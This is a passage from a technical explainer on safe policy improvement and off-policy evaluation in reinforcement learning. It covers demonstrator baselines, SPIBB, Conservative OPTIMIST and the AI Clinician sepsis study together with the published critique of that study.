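The required level depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. If A and B would each keep treating half of the patients, the required level is their average, 0.55. If the hospital could send every patient to A, or train B to act like A, the required level is A's, 0.59. The always-L target is better than both, but proving that it exceeds 0.59 takes about 41,000 trajectories with mixture weights, or 7,500 of A's own trajectories.

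The best demonstrator's level is also harder to estimate. Suppose 12 clinicians each treat 80 similar patients, and every clinician has a true survival rate of 80%. The highest of the 12 observed rates will be about 87% on average. A test that required this rate would reject policies that are better than every clinician. In real charts, the clinician with the best results may also have had the easiest cases.

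The demonstrators' average performance is itself an estimate. With 1,000 patients and a survival rate of 80%, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. To account for this uncertainty, the evaluator can require the lower bound on the target policy's performance to exceed an upper bound on the demonstrators' performance, and split the permitted error rate between the two bounds.

Another option is to fit one policy to all the demonstrators and use that policy's value as the level. This works in the running example, where the pooled policy plays L half the time and has a value of exactly 0.55. It fails if the recorded state leaves out something that matters. For example, if the only reward is 1 for playing L twice, the demonstrators average 0.41 but the pooled policy has a value of 0.25. A new policy with a value of 0.30 would then pass the safety test even though it is worse than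 current practice.

Fitting errors can also lower the level a new policy must beat. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) includes a test of imitations of a single known policy in a helicopter simulation. The true policy scored 2.27 on average. With 10,000 recorded transitions, a neural network's imitation scored 1.88, and an imitation based on counting actions in nearby states scored 1.26. Anyone testing against the second imitation could accept a policy much worse than the one that produced the data.

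### Copying the demonstrators where data are scarce

Simão and colleagues use the fitted policy for a different purpose. Their starting point is *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, or SPIBB, a method that builds caution into the search. It learns a model of the environment from the data and looks for the best policy in that model. For any action that occurs fewer than a set number of times in a state, the new policy has to keep the baseline's probability. *Soft-SPIBB* allows small departures from the baseline instead, with a limit that is tighter where data are scarce. The guarantee has the form

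$$\Pr\big(V(\pi)\ge V(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ge1-\delta$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $\zeta$ is the permitted shortfall.

The original method requires the baseline's exact probabilities. Simão and colleagues replace them with the observed action frequencies in each state. To prove that this is safe, they split the new policy's advantage over the true baseline into its advantage over the fitted baseline and the gap between the two baselines. The permitted shortfall then becomes

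$$\hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

and the error rate rises to $\delta+2\delta'$. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $N$ is the number of trajectories. With 50 states, 4 actions and $\delta'=0.01$, reducing the extra shortfall to a tenth of the largest possible return takes about 124,000 trajectories.

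The experiments needed far less data. Simão and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, and data sets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. Fitting the baseline slightly improved the average performance of both methods, but made the worst 1% of results worse when data were scarce. The table gives Soft-SPIBB's results in the helicopter task, for which the researchers generated 1,000 data sets per method.

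| Baseline used | Average score, 10,000 transitions | Better than the true baseline, 10,000 transitions | Better than the true baseline, 3,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 3.54 | 100% | 99% |
| Neural network | 3.30 | 99.6% | 76% |
| Counts in nearby states | 3.45 | 98% | 78.5% |

With 3,000 transitions and a baseline it had to fit, the method failed to improve on the true policy in more than a fifth of cases. An ordinary deep reinforcement learning method improved on the true policy in only 0.1% of cases.

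The proof assumes one baseline policy. With several demonstrators, the pooled fit is still a reasonable baseline if the state contains everything that affects later outcomes, because it then visits states and takes actions as often as the demonstrators do on average. SPIBB uses no trajectory weights, so the factor $\kappa$ does not apply. If the state is incomplete, copying the pooled policy can be harmful. For example, it may alternate between two clinicians' treatments, which may be worse than giving either treatment consistently.

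### Staying above a baseline during learning

Daoudi and colleagues apply a safety test before every new trajectory. Their algorithm, Conservative OPTIMIST, starts with a known baseline and proposes whichever policy has the highest upper confidence bound. It may run the proposal $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ only if

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big(\check V_k(\pi_l)-\beta_k(\pi_l)\big)\ge(1-\alpha)\,k\,V(\pi_b)$$

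Otherwise, the algorithm runs the baseline. $\check V_k$ is the estimate with truncated mixture weights, $\beta_k$ is the width of the confidence interval, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the baseline's performance the user is willing to lose. If the baseline's value is unknown, the algorithm uses an upper bound instead.

Mixture weights suit this problem because the algorithm knows the action probabilities of every policy it has run.

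The condition applies to cumulative performance, so it permits individual bad episodes. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.55 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. After 100 baseline episodes, the algorithm can run about 11 episodes of a policy whose lower bound is 0 without violating the condition. This may be acceptable for advertisements, but a hospital would probably want a separate test for each policy.

Daoudi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, cumulative performance stays above the required level in every episode. They also bound the *regret*, the total return lost compared with always running the best policy. If the average squared weights are bounded, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does without the safety condition, which adds only a logarithmic term. However, the confidence bound they use is stated for independent draws from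 fixed policies, while their algorithm uses past results to choose each new policy.

In a 3 × 4 gridworld with $\alpha=0.1$, the algorithm never violated the condition, though a method that learned a model of the environment had lower regret. In a continuous version of mountain car with 300 steps, the theoretical confidence intervals were too wide to be practical. With their width capped at 100, learning took more than 5,000 episodes, so Daoudi and colleagues capped it at 20 and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, for a baseline with a value of 17. They observed no violations in five runs, but the theorem does not cover intervals narrowed in this way.

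An earlier experiment by Azize and Gaizi shows how the condition helps when learning fails. In an inventory-control problem, the learner could choose only among linear policies, but the best policy was a threshold rule. Without the condition, the learner did worse than the baseline over 10,000 steps, and with the condition it stayed close to the baseline.

For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues replace importance weights with fitted Q-evaluation because of the curse of horizon. They combine it with either a bootstrap or a set of separately trained models. This method kept a learner close to its baseline early in training on CartPole and mostly safe on two simulated robots. The robot experiments required a stricter condition than the nominal one because the value estimates were too high.

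### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical use of these methods is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it on 17,083 admissions to one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, 2018). They grouped patients' readings into 750 states and the doses into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours for up to 72 hours. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

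The researchers built 500 models from different groupings of the Boston data. They computed a self-normalized estimate and a bootstrap lower bound for each model's recommended policy on a fifth of the data, and kept the model with the highest bound. At the other hospitals, the chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians.

Using separate hospitals protects this second comparison from luck in the selection. But each grouping of patients produced its own estimate of the clinicians' policy as well as a treatment policy, so the search could favour groupings whose denominators made the recommendations look good. Komorowski and colleagues tested how sensitive the result was to this estimate by holding the recommended policy fixed and using 500 different estimates of the clinicians' policy. The recommended policy's 95% lower bound exceeded the clinicians'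 95% upper bound in only 66.4% of cases. They note that the selection procedure had discarded models for which the estimated clinicians' policy led to a low value.

All 500 estimates also treat the clinicians as a single policy. The paper describes variation in sepsis treatment as extreme, and some of it probably comes from clinicians' habits. If some clinicians consistently give less fluid, as the system recommends, multiplying the pooled probabilities understates how often long low-fluid trajectories occur. Self-normalization removes only the part of this error that all the relevant trajectories share. The size of the remaining error is unknown because the study used only the pooled policy.

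Long trajectories also make the estimate fragile. The recommended policy is deterministic, so Komorowski and colleagues softened it to follow each recommendation 99% of the time. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement divides a trajectory's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal. The estimate therefore relies mostly on patients whose doctors agreed with the system at nearly every step. Doctors gave fluid doses close to the recommendation only about 36% of the time.

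Jeter and colleagues challenged the results in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). One of their criticisms was that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the clinicians. The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that when the estimator evaluates this policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician avoids this problem because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

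That answer explains the strange score but does not show that the method is reliable. Reweighting would correct for the better health of untreated patients if the propensities were correct, there were enough data, and the state captured how ill patients are. The high score suggests that at least one of these conditions failed, and the same failure could affect the score of any policy, including one that recommends more drugs. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* also warns that withholding treatment from critically ill patients can score misleadingly well, and cites earlier work arguing that all off-policy evaluation is unreliable for sepsis.

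The critics' evidence also has limits. According to the reply, Jeter and colleagues used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. The developers also showed that patients received the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But in the other 237, each match between the treatment given and the recommendation multiplies the weight by about 20 or more.

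As further support, the reply cites a simulation in which the developers ran patients under their estimate of the clinicians' policy. Mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. A pooled model can pass this check and still give the wrong trajectory weights. In the running example, simulating the pooled policy reproduces the demonstrators' average return, but the same model badly overestimates the value of the always-L target.

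The developers wrote in 2019 that the system was far from ready for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing. Other intensive-care research, such as *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, also uses a single physicians' policy for comparison. Methods from 2026 address separate parts of the problem. Huh and Seo's estimator handles several demonstrators but only single decisions, while *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* addresses uncertainty about causes in sequences of decisions.

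Doctors may also choose not to follow the recommendations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies how such advice affects their decisions. A safety test that assumes doctors always follow the advice may evaluate a policy that no ward ever carries out. In the version of the running example where L is better, the always-L target is worth 0.60. If A and B followed that advice for half of their decisions and otherwise kept their habits, their average return would rise to 0.575, half of the improvement the test evaluated.
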